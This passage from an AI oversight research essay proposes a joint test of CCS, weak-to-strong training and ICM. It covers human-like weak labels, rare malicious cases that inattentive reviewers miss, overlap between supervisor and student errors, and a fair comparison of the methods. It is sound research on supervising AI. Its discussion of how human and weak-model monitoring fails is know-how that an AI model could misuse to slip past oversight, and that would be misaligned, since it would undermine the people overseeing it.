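Nobody seems to have run CCS, weak-to-strong training and ICM together on data with these difficulties. The testbeds for the Claude agents applied weak-to-strong and unsupervised methods to the same items, but the weak labels came from a small model. Anyone designing a test of all three would have to settle several questions that the existing datasets leave open.

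Weak labels with human-like errors are the hardest thing to supply. A student model can average out random mistakes, but it tends to learn systematic ones. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic human error, none of which small models obviously share.

One way to get such labels is to limit people's time. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, paid workers to write answers and compare replies under time limits, and used the results to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Replies to instructions have no gold labels in the strict sense, so GPT-4o judged the outcome against reference answers. The same approach would work on two-answer data with firm labels.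 For instance, workers could judge each TruthfulQA claim in ten seconds without internet access.

Using the quirky datasets instead would take less work, because Bob's answers are already a full set of systematically wrong labels. An experimenter could use them as weak supervision for an unmodified base model. This would be a severe test, because a strong student could learn Bob's rule exactly. Mixing Bob's answers with correct labels in different proportions would show how common a mistake has to be before the student adopts it.

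Accuracy alone is a poor measure of weak labels when failures are rare. If a tired reviewer checks 1,000 command sequences, ten of them malicious, and marks every one as safe, the labels are 99% accurate but contain no information about which sequences are dangerous. UK AISI raises a related concern that human auditors find it hard to stay attentive when nearly everything they see is fine. Rare failures would therefore both unbalance the training data and make the weak labels worse, and a test that varies only one of these would miss their combined effect.

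The overlap between the supervisor's errors and the student's also matters. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examined 12 pairs of models on 15 of the original weak-to-strong tasks and found that students gained more when they initially differed more from their supervisors. More capable models also tended to make more similar mistakes. A supervisor and student that make different errors could therefore produce a large gain that would not carry over to people supervising a model trained on human writing. Publishing each method's answers item by item would let readers check the overlap. It would also show whether a method errs on different questions from the existing sources, which averages hide. Mallen and colleagues point out that such a method is useful even if it is no more accurate than those sources.

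Every item should have a gold label, a weak label and a label for the competing feature, such as political leaning. For example, a statement might be accurate, left-wing and marked false by a hurried worker. With many items labelled this way, an experimenter could see whether a method followed the facts, the politics or the worker. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these when two of them usually agree.

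Researchers should then test the methods on each difficulty separately and in combination. A distractor, an unbalanced training set and unanswerable items can each be present or absent, which gives eight versions of a dataset. Weak-to-strong training needs to be tested on the unbalanced versions as much as CCS does, because the usual confidence loss assumes that half of the answers are positive. The unanswerable items could include political opinions and questions about events after the model's training data end. The experimenters would know the answers to the questions about later events, but the model could not, so its confidence should be low.

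A fair comparison also requires giving every method the same information. If weak labels or easy questions are available for choosing when to stop training a student, they should also be available for choosing a CCS probe's sign and layer. ICM's groups of related answers would have to come from something other than the gold labels. Fine-tuning should be the same for every method's labels, so that differences in the final scores reflect the labels rather than how the model learned from them.
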